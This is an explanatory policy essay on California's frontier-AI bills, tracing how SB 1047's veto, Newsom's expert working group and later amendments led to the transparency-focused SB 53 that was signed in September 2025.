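# Whether the defeat of California's SB 1047 paved the way for SB 53

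## What happened between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills about frontier models, meaning AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and allowed legal action against those who failed to. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report what they are doing about such risks.

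People often treat SB 53 as an outgrowth of SB 1047's defeat. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, titled a July 2025 article *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The idea is plausible but vague, and people who agree with it may have quite different claims in mind. This section covers the events first and then those claims.

### How a California bill becomes law

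A legislator introduces a bill in either the 40-seat Senate or the 80-seat Assembly. Policy committees hear it, as does an appropriations committee if the bill would cost the state money. The full house votes, and then the other house goes through the same steps. If the second house changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The legislator can amend the bill many times along the way, and can start with a one-sentence placeholder and add the real text months later. A vote count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the members voted on.

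The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, though CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom covering state politics, notes that this rarely happens. Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the roughly 1,200 bills that the legislature passed in 2024, so a veto was an ordinary and foreseeable risk for any contested bill.

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, not its sponsor as in Congress. A sponsor is an outside organisation that helps draft the bill, promote it and decide how much to concede. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that his side had tried to balance protecting the public with the AI companies' concerns in the whistleblower provisions.

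### SB 1047, from introduction to veto

Wiener's first attempt was SB 294, an "intent bill" he published in September 2023, before SB 1047. It could not move through the legislature at that stage of the year and served to collect comments. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, frontier developers would disclose their plans for safety testing and face strong liability for foreseeable harm, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies. Much of SB 1047 and SB 53 is recognisable in these proposals.

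SB 1047 followed on 7 February 2024. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener named its three sponsors that day: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, now Encode AI; and Economic Security California, whose director, Teri Olle, praised CalCompute in particular. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) page lists ten amended versions between March and August. The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed a later version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate concurred 30–9 the next day. Over that summer, technology industry groups and several of California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, spoke out against the bill.

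Newsom vetoed the bill a month later and explained why in a letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He objected first to the bill's threshold, which was based on cost and computing power. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used, so strict standards would apply even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted any framework to be based on what he called "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

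The rest of the letter is unusually friendly for a veto. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He wrote that safety protocols must be adopted, with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He committed to working with the legislature and outside experts on a path forward, "including legislation and regulation".

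Newsom raised no objection to liability as such or to third-party audits, yet SB 53 neither creates new liability for harm caused by AI nor requires audits. His first objection applies to SB 53 at least as well as to SB 1047, because SB 53 keeps the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 is therefore hard to read as SB 1047 with the governor's stated complaints fixed. Wiener could most easily meet the complaint about evidence, and Newsom gave him the means to do so by convening the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models after the veto to study what guardrails would work. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group.

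At the time, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). An override was never likely, because it needed two-thirds of the Assembly, or 54 votes, and SB 1047 had won 48 there. The bill had enough support in the Senate, where it had won 30 votes and an override needed 27 (California State Senate, *Senate Supplemental File*, 2024). The legislature had 60 days to act (California State Assembly, 2024), and the session ended on 30 November without an override.

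### SB 53, in three versions

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 with only one substantive sentence. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025) declares an intent to pass legislation that would establish safeguards for frontier models and build state capacity for the use of AI, and that might include the findings of Governor Newsom's expert working group. The group had not yet published anything, so Wiener tied his bill to its work before he could know what it would recommend.

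On 27 February, Wiener replaced the placeholder with a modest bill containing two parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and CalCompute, a plan for public computing. According to MultiState, some AI safety advocates were disappointed that the bill left out SB 1047's reporting and auditing requirements. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records no timely opposition, and after a 13–0 vote the committee recommended the bill for the consent calendar, the list for measures that nobody expects to debate. The full Senate passed this version 37–0 on 28 May. The vote shows that senators would support these two measures, but not how they would have voted on transparency requirements, because the bill had none.

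The expansion came on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report of 17 June. A draft had been out since March, when CalMatters (2025) reported that it urged lawmakers to bring more transparency to how companies make and run AI models. The expanded bill would require large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 16 July, presents the new text as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and as narrower than SB 1047. The committee approved the bill 9–0 and made it somewhat stricter, adding annual third-party audits from 2030.

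In late August, Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry while trying to persuade Newsom to sign the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). By 5 September, amendments had removed the audit requirement, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The same Assembly committee wrote in its second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that these changes were made "to address opposition concerns". In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Wiener credits the governor with "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that Newsom's staff also had a hand in the drafting.

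The Assembly passed the final text 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate concurred 29–8 on 13 September, by the dated record in Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025). Newsom signed sixteen days later. The floor votes on the two bills look like this side by side:

| Bill | Date | House | Ayes–noes | Text before the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 21 May 2024 | Senate | 32–1 | Version of 16 May |
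| SB 1047 | 28 August 2024 | Assembly | 48–16 | Final version, of 22 August |
| SB 1047 | 29 August 2024 | Senate (concurrence) | 30–9 | Final version |
| SB 53 | 28 May 2025 | Senate | 37–0 | Whistleblowers and CalCompute only |
| SB 53 | 12 September 2025 | Assembly | 59–7 | Final transparency version, of 5 September |
| SB 53 | 13 September 2025 | Senate (concurrence) | 29–8 | Final transparency version |

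The roll-call list in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records 29–8 as the Senate's concurrence vote, though some online summaries attribute it to the Assembly. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, but that count dates from before the full roll call was available.

The two concurrence votes, 30–9 and 29–8, are nearly the same. SB 53 received eleven more ayes in the Assembly, but SB 1047 had also passed there by three to one. The legislature was willing to pass a frontier AI bill in both 2024 and 2025. The decisive change was the governor's decision, so explaining why SB 53 became law mostly requires explaining why Newsom signed it.

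Two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53: Encode, and Economic Security California under the name of its Action arm. The Secure AI Project, another AI safety policy group, replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. On the day of the signing, Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025) described the law as the end of a "multi-year campaign". A winning sponsor has good reason to describe it that way, but the people behind the two bills did overlap.

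### Three meanings of "paved the way"

Somebody who says that SB 1047 paved the way for SB 53 might mean that, without SB 1047, California would not have enacted transparency requirements for frontier developers at around that time. This necessity claim is worth arguing about only if it covers any law of that kind. It is trivially true of SB 53's exact text, because the bill's first draft names a working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047.

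The weaker likelihood claim is that SB 1047 made California more likely to enact a law of this kind by the end of 2025. The necessity claim adds that without SB 1047, the probability of such a law would have been zero or close to it. The likelihood claim can be true even if such a law had a fair chance without SB 1047.

The content claim is that SB 1047 shaped the contents of SB 53. It is logically separate from the other two claims, because Wiener could have copied whole sections of SB 1047 into a bill that was going to pass anyway. He could also have learned from SB 1047 what to leave out. This is the easiest of the three claims to support, since one can compare the texts. But CalCompute and the disclosure of safety plans were already in SB 294, Wiener's 2023 framework, so their presence in both later bills may show only that he kept the same ideas.

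The other two claims have the same problem. Wiener, Encode and Economic Security California were worried about catastrophic risk both before and after SB 1047. Two bills from the same people would resemble each other, and one would follow the other, even if the first had not helped the second.

### Proposal and defeat

For all three claims, it also matters whether SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 because Wiener proposed it or because Newsom vetoed it. Judging the effect of the proposal requires imagining 2024 without the bill, and therefore without its campaign, coalition, tested legal text, or legislators already on record. To judge the effect of the veto, one has to assume all of those still existed but Newsom signed the bill.

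If SB 1047 had been signed, California would have had a stricter law from the autumn of 2024, and SB 53 would have had very little left to do. In that sense SB 53 depended on the defeat, though supporters of SB 1047 would have preferred the stricter law. The veto may also have led to events that made a narrower law easier to pass than it would have been if nobody had tried in 2024.

Accounts differ on whether SB 53 grew out of SB 1047's introduction or its defeat. In *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (2025), Cristiano Lima-Strong of Tech Policy Press writes that the path to SB 53 "kicked off in earnest" when Wiener introduced the earlier bill. The statement Wiener's office gave for the Senate's floor analysis begins instead with the veto and the working group.

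It also matters that SB 1047 was vetoed rather than defeated in the legislature. Newsom promised further legislation in writing because the bill had reached his desk and he had to give a reason for returning it. If it had died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August 2024, he would have had no veto to explain and might never have convened the working group.

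## What changed when liability gave way to transparency?

SB 1047 would have let the state sue frontier developers for careless work on dangerous models. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they handle the risks, and penalises the largest ones if they mislead the public or break their own published rules. Most of the bills' other differences follow from this difference.

The bills also define the danger differently. SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The table compares the final text of the California Legislature's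 *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, or that adapt such a model at a cost above $10 million; no revenue test | Basic duties for all frontier developers; main duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
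| Duty of care | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm; no release while such a risk remains | None |
| Pre-release testing | Developers must assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests | No set standard; large developers publish summaries of the assessments they make under their own frameworks |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training starts | Not required |
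| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Published safety framework | Required, with redactions; the Attorney General can see the full text | Required of large developers, with redactions; no provision for the state to see the full text |
| Incident reporting | To the Attorney General within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of critical harm | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, mostly for events that have already caused harm; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
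| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers | Safety staff who report catastrophic dangers; any employee who reports a breach of the law |
| CalCompute | Plan due by January 2026, if funded | Plan due by January 2027, if funded |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation, if the violation causes harm or imminent danger; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

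SB 53 also leaves out SB 1047's state board, which would have overseen the rules, and its requirement that data centres check which customers were buying enough computing power to train a frontier model.

SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in a few places. SB 1047 would have made developers keep their test results and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance, but it would not have required them to publish the results. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments each time it releases a new frontier model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and publish its reasons for any material change to its safety framework.

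SB 1047's duty of care was less new than the fight over it might suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that reasonable care is already the default standard in common law, which is judge-made. Someone harmed by an AI model can try to sue the developer for negligence with or without either bill, since both left existing remedies in place. SB 1047 would have added enforcement by the Attorney General, who could go to court before anyone was hurt, and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers.

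### One accident under both bills

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million on the computing power to train a frontier model. In its safety framework, the company promises to add a particular safeguard before releasing any model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. Testers find that the new model can do this, but managers release it without the safeguard to meet a launch date. Three months later, the model attacks a regional power grid without human direction. The attack kills 60 people and causes $700 million in damage.

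Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that the company had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk and had failed to carry out its own safety plan. To decide whether the company took reasonable care, a court would have looked at how good the plan was, whether the company followed it, how it compared with rivals' plans, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million, a tenth of the training cost. The state could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and a court order to stop the company from offering the model.

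Under SB 53, the deaths are not themselves a violation. The company did break its own framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million, or 0.05% of its annual revenue. If it also claimed publicly that it had followed the framework, that false statement could cost it up to another $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press divided the maximum fine by 50 victims and got $20,000 per life, but that figure makes the law sound tougher than it is. The fine is for breaking the disclosure rules or the framework, so a company that did neither would owe nothing.

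The two bills differ more if the facts of this example change slightly. If the company had never promised the safeguard, and its documents were honest and on time, the Attorney General would have no case under SB 53, whereas under SB 1047 the weak plan would have counted against the company. If criminals had directed the attack using precise instructions from the model, SB 1047 would have covered it. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, a limit that the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises. If the company's revenue had been $400 million, it would have needed no framework and faced no civil penalty under SB 53's transparency rules.

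The victims' families could still sue for negligence in all these cases. SB 53 might even help them, since a promise the company published and then broke would be useful evidence of carelessness.

### What SB 53 lost between July and September 2025

Much of this gap existed before the final negotiations, since the 8 July version already had no liability for harm and no shutdown requirement. The Assembly privacy committee then strengthened the bill without adding either. It cut the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, after its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, questioned Wiener about the higher figure. Its amendments would also have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, explain why they had decided to release it, and tell the state when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds.

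The committee's most important addition was an annual audit, in which outside auditors would have checked whether each large developer followed its safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It accepted that there were too few qualified auditors, so it delayed the requirement until 2030 to let the market grow.

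The audits disappeared in the September amendments, along with the higher penalties and the lower revenue threshold. The Assembly privacy committee listed several less prominent losses in its second analysis:

- The Attorney General lost the power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will make recommendations to the legislature instead.
- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use. They would send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.
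- Statements that were false but reasonable and made in good faith became exempt from the ban on misleading the public.
- Several kinds of safety incident became reportable only if they had caused actual harm.

The last change matters most for stolen models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a thief who has them can train away the safeguards. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of the weights. The final text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, when reporting can do little to prevent that harm. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks, told the San Francisco Public Press that any theft of the weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure.

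Whistleblower protection shrank too. According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Contractors lost protection even though, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The Institute adds that the penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, though whistleblowers can also sue.

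SB 53 can protect employees before any harm has occurred, so the newspaper overstates the law's limits when it describes protection as coming only afterward. To be protected for reporting a concern, a safety employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Any employee can also report a violation of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company lied about its framework, but has much less protection when reporting that it is about to release something dangerous without breaking any law.

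Some changes strengthened the bill. The July version exempted developers with revenue of $100 million or less, but the final law gives all frontier developers some basic duties, including incident reporting. It also explicitly requires large developers to "comply with" their frameworks, whereas the July text required them only to write, implement and publish their protocols.

It is hard to say who asked for which change, and the public record does not show whether Newsom, the companies or Wiener himself wanted the audits removed. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said the AI company Anthropic gave technical assistance and Wiener talked to TechNet, a technology trade group. Wiener said in mid-September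 that he could not recall many of the details, and his office declined to say who was behind individual edits.

### How much of SB 1047 survived?

Some of SB 53's early supporters were unhappy with the result. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, told the San Francisco Public Press that if this were the only AI safety law California ever enacted, it would be "nowhere near good enough". *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, a well-known supporter of SB 1047, calling that bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", and SB 53 falls well below that minimum.

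Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, defends the law as "evidence-generating policy". He told the San Francisco Public Press that nobody yet knows what the main harms from AI will be, and that disclosure can help lawmakers aim later rules at the right problems. This is a reasonable case for starting with transparency but a poor defence of the September cuts, because audits and near-miss reports would have supplied that kind of evidence.

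Anthropic makes a different argument in its letter to the Assembly privacy committee. It notes that leading companies, including Anthropic, already publish safety policies and test results, and argues that without a law, competition could give them growing reasons to cut back on both. SB 53 would put the same disclosure duties on every covered company, so none could gain an advantage by disclosing less. But the law does much more to preserve disclosure than safety measures, because a company can weaken its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

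It is also unclear how many companies must follow these rules. The San Francisco Public Press counted five: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The Institute for Law & AI counted only developers publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. In January 2026 it found two, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also had enough revenue for the main duties to apply.

The enforceable safety framework is the most important provision that SB 53 kept from SB 1047. It gives the state some power over a company's conduct as well as its paperwork, and California had nothing like it before. But SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the framework was good enough, while SB 53 leaves that judgement to the company that wrote it. That is a large loss for anyone who supported SB 1047 because of its duty of care.

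### Did a weaker bill simply meet weaker resistance?

The simplest explanation for SB 53's success is that it required less, so fewer people opposed it. Wiener clearly wanted opponents to notice the difference. When he announced the July amendments on social media, he ended one message with "No liability", MultiState reported. The Assembly privacy committee called the September version "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". In its letter of support, Anthropic contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

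Fewer organisations opposed SB 53 than SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047. The Assembly privacy committee listed nine opponents of SB 53 in September 2025, and four of those were opposed unless Wiener amended it further. The two counts may come from different stages of the legislative process, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

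The September concessions seem to have won over few of the remaining critics. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were formally opposed to the bill in both July and September, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted amendments both times. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes, but the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association discussed the 5 September text in a joint letter. They thanked Wiener for the improvements but objected to the whistleblower rules, the reporting deadlines and a $1 million fine for what might be a "paperwork error". They also complained that the revenue threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models, which is close to Newsom's first objection to SB 1047.

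SB 1047's own history is another reason for doubt, because it too was weakened in the legislature. Kohler describes 2024 amendments that limited the state's power to act before harm occurred, removed criminal penalties for perjury, and replaced a standard of "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Newsom still vetoed it. If SB 53 became law because it was weaker, the important change was probably dropping liability altogether.

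The explanation also has to depend mainly on Newsom, because the legislature had passed the stronger bill by similar margins. A maximum fine of $1 million is hardly the "severe consequences for bad actors" that his veto message called for, but he may have had objections to liability that he didn't mention there. His office took part in the talks before the September cuts, and he signed the resulting bill. This is consistent with his wanting a milder bill, but it does not show that he would have vetoed the July version.

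If SB 53 had passed only because it was weaker, SB 1047 would have done little to pave the way for it. Wiener could have proposed a transparency bill in early 2024 and perhaps passed it a year sooner. He would have learned from SB 1047 only what the governor would refuse, and the veto message did not make that very clear.

SB 53's relative weakness also cannot explain why Wiener came back with a transparency bill. If he had only wanted to avoid a fight, he could have kept the modest bill that the Senate passed in May 2025. Instead, he made it much more demanding in July, which brought back opponents who had shown little interest in the earlier version. He must have thought that a stronger bill now had a chance of becoming law. He made the change soon after the working group's final report and chose the transparency approach it had recommended, though many other kinds of bill would also have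 been weaker than SB 1047.

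## Did the governor's expert report make a second bill acceptable?

Newsom announced the working group on the day he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener expanded SB 53 three weeks after the group published its final report. The group is the easiest link between the veto and the law to document, but the effect of its report is less clear. Wiener may have taken new ideas from it, or it may have changed Newsom's mind. Newsom may also have been ready to sign a bill like SB 53 anyway and found it useful to be able to cite experts.

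### The group and its timetable

The California Governor's Office covered both the veto of SB 1047 and the new expert group in one press release, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Newsom asked the experts to help develop "workable guardrails" based on a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading. He wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 lacked this kind of analysis.

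Of the three leaders, Fei-Fei Li was a known critic of SB 1047. Her op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024), appeared eight weeks before the veto. She argued that no developer can predict every use of a model, so holding the original developer liable for misuse would make developers defensive. She also thought the shutdown requirement would scare people away from building on open models, which academic researchers depend on, and called the bill's threshold arbitrary. According to Fortune (2024), Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress who opposed the bill sided with her. Gary Marcus, a writer on AI, replied in an open letter that parts of her account did not match his understanding of the bill.

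Li did not oppose regulation in general, and she ended the op-ed by offering to work with Wiener on a better bill. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes took no position on SB 1047 in their statements on the day of the veto. Cuéllar spoke of "real risks that require sustained, careful judgment", and Chayes talked about supporting innovation while guarding against grave harms.

With Li as a leader, the group was unlikely to recommend SB 1047 again. But if it did recommend new rules, opponents of the bill could hardly dismiss them as the work of its supporters.

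In December 2024, the group's leaders said they planned to release a draft in early 2025 and a final report by the summer, for both the governor and the legislature (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2024). Wiener introduced his one-sentence version of SB 53 less than four weeks later, so he could expect the recommendations in time to write them into the bill before the session ended in September.

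The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), added material on companies' internal use of AI and on whistleblowers who are not employees. It also strengthened the draft's criticism of thresholds based only on computing power and its advice that incident reporting should start with a narrow set of events.

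The report also added new evidence of danger. Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. This evidence appears in a section on what had changed since the veto of SB 1047. A governor who wanted to sign a frontier AI bill in 2025 could cite it to explain that the facts had changed since 2024.

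### What the group argued

The group took no position on any bill. It began with what the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, calls an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may adopt useless rules if they act early or be too late if they wait for proof. The group proposed starting with rules that produce evidence. It also argued that evidence includes forecasts and simulations as well as past harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive.

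Three histories support this argument. The first is the internet's. Its designers built it for a small community of trusted users. In 1988, a graduate student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Researchers had already warned about weak security, but the weaknesses remained when the internet became commercial. The group concluded that safety is easier to build in early.

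The other two histories are about companies that knew more than they admitted. Tobacco companies paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm from smoking while their own research confirmed it. In a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, researchers warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts uncertain. The group argued that in both cases, outside access to the evidence could have led to better policy much sooner.

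Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outside testing. The group agreed that AI companies' motives might be different. A more serious problem is that the group chose these cases knowing how they ended. The cases can show that disclosure would have helped where the danger was real, but not how often disclosure rules cost a lot and reveal little. The group also discussed three regulatory successes, involving pesticides, building codes and seat belts, but some commenters still wanted examples of policy failures. The group's best reply on cost is that companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

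The tobacco and oil cases also support checking what companies disclose. If a company is willing to mislead the public, requiring it to describe its own safety practices will achieve little unless somebody can check the description. The group recognised this and called its approach "trust but verify". The state would rely on developers to describe their models, because they know the most about them, and would make it possible for others to test those descriptions with the help of outside evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports.

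### From recommendations to clauses

The table compares the group's recommendations with the law as Newsom signed it, and with what Wiener had proposed before the report appeared.

| What the group favoured | In SB 53 as signed? | Proposed earlier by Wiener? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety and security practices | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, in SB 294 and SB 1047 |
| Explaining pre-release tests, including outside testers' access and independence | Partly: summaries of results and the extent of outside involvement | Partly: SB 1047 required test records and audits |
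| Attention to risks from internal use | Yes, in confidential summaries to the state | Not as a separate report |
| Disclosing where training data comes from | No | No |
| Tracking how people use models across the economy | No | No |
| Independent assessment of developers' safety claims | No requirement | Yes, through annual audits in SB 1047 |
| Legal protection for outside safety researchers | No | No |
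| Protecting whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, in SB 1047 and the February version of SB 53 |
| Incident reports, compulsory for developers and voluntary for others | Yes | Partly: SB 1047 required them from developers |
| A narrow definition of reportable incidents at first | Yes | No, SB 1047's was wider |
| Not relying on computing power alone to decide who is covered | Partly: the main duties also depend on revenue | Yes, SB 1047 added a cost test |
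| A way to update the thresholds | Partly: a state department recommends changes to the legislature | Yes, through regulations under SB 1047 |

CalCompute is missing from the first column because the group treated public funding for AI research as outside its task.

Wiener did not need the report to think of a transparency bill, because most of what SB 53 and the report have in common was already in SB 1047. The group noted that SB 1047 had aimed, in part, at transparency about safety practices. It also reported that by June 2025, lawmakers in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would make frontier developers publish safety protocols and undergo annual audits.

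The clearest borrowing is a clause about outside testers. The group wanted the public to know how much time and access these testers had before a model's release, whether the developer paid them, and whether it limited what they could disclose. The July version of SB 53, as the Assembly privacy committee summarised it, closely followed this by requiring developers to publish the time and extent of the testers' access, whether they were independent, and any constraints on their work. By September, the clause only required developers to state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

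The other September cuts only partly match the report. Limiting several kinds of incident report to cases of actual harm fits the group's advice to start narrowly so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. But the group also wanted officials to review the criteria often and suggested letting them widen the criteria, whereas SB 53 leaves any widening to the legislature.

Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million is harder to reconcile with the report. The group warned against general measures of company size because a small developer can build an influential and risky model, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. It accepted that a revenue test can make sense if the aim is to protect startups, which was the committee's reason for adding one in July. But a $500 million threshold also spares companies that are hardly startups, such as one with $400 million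 in revenue.

Removing the audits weakened the "verify" half of the formula more than any other change. The committee had cited the report when it added them. Without audits, the law relies on whistleblowers, incident reports and the penalty for misleading statements to check on companies. Each is useful, but none gives an outsider regular access to a company that is behaving badly and hiding it. When Newsom signed the bill, the group's three leaders gave it measured praise, writing in a joint statement published by the Office of the Governor of California that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

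In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, the research institute Cuéllar led when he joined the group, published a longer assessment, *Trust but Verify*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) trace SB 53's approach to the California report and call the law a critical first step. They write that California still needs better outside evaluation of models and needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The September amendments weakened the bill in both areas, among others.

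The new report is a guide to carrying out the law, and its writers are not neutral about where the law came from. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, and Cuéllar, who has since moved to Anthropic, also worked on both. They give the approach too much credit when they write that it lets government bodies verify companies' claims, because SB 53 gives the state no auditors and no right to see the unredacted safety frameworks.

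### New ideas, persuasion or cover?

Scholars of government have long doubted that officials commission research only to find out what to do. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Carol Weiss distinguished research that helps solve a problem from research that officials use to support a position they already hold or to delay a decision. Christina Boswell argued in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009) that expertise can lend authority to an institution or a policy even when it has no effect on the policy's content.

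A governor's expert report could help a bill by giving its author new ideas, giving the governor a reason to change position, or endorsing a decision the governor had already made. These can overlap, but each would leave different evidence.

If the report supplied ideas, SB 53 should contain provisions that appear in the report and in none of Wiener's earlier proposals. It contains a few, such as voluntary incident reports from the public and separate summaries of the risks from internal use. These provisions are worth having, but they are unlikely to have decided whether the bill became law.

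Newsom had no known objection to transparency requirements before he read the report, which suggests that it did not change his mind about them. The 17 AI bills he signed in the month before the veto included AB 2013, which makes developers publish information about their training data, and SB 942, which requires providers of AI systems to help people identify AI-generated content. In his veto message, he also accepted that developers needed safety protocols.

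If Newsom really changed his position on anything, it was most likely the computing threshold, which he criticised in SB 1047 and accepted in SB 53. The report gave him some support, since the group thought that computing power might work as a simple first filter for finding developers who need closer attention. But the group also listed the measure's weaknesses at length, so if he still disliked such thresholds, he could have quoted the report against SB 53. Either the objection had never mattered much to him, or he had decided to accept a threshold despite it.

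Ratification is the remaining explanation, and it fits the public record best. By September 2024 Newsom had accepted that California should regulate frontier AI in some way, but nothing public shows that he had already settled on transparency requirements or that he told the group what to conclude. Internal memos or frank accounts from his staff could show whether he would have signed a similar bill without the report, but his public statements cannot, because he would have praised the experts either way.

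Ratification can still affect the outcome, because a governor who is privately willing to sign a bill may hold back if he has no good public explanation. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last frontier AI bill, so signing the next one could have looked like a retreat under pressure. The report let him present his decision as the end of a process he had started. His office did so at the signing, describing SB 53 as building on recommendations he had called for.

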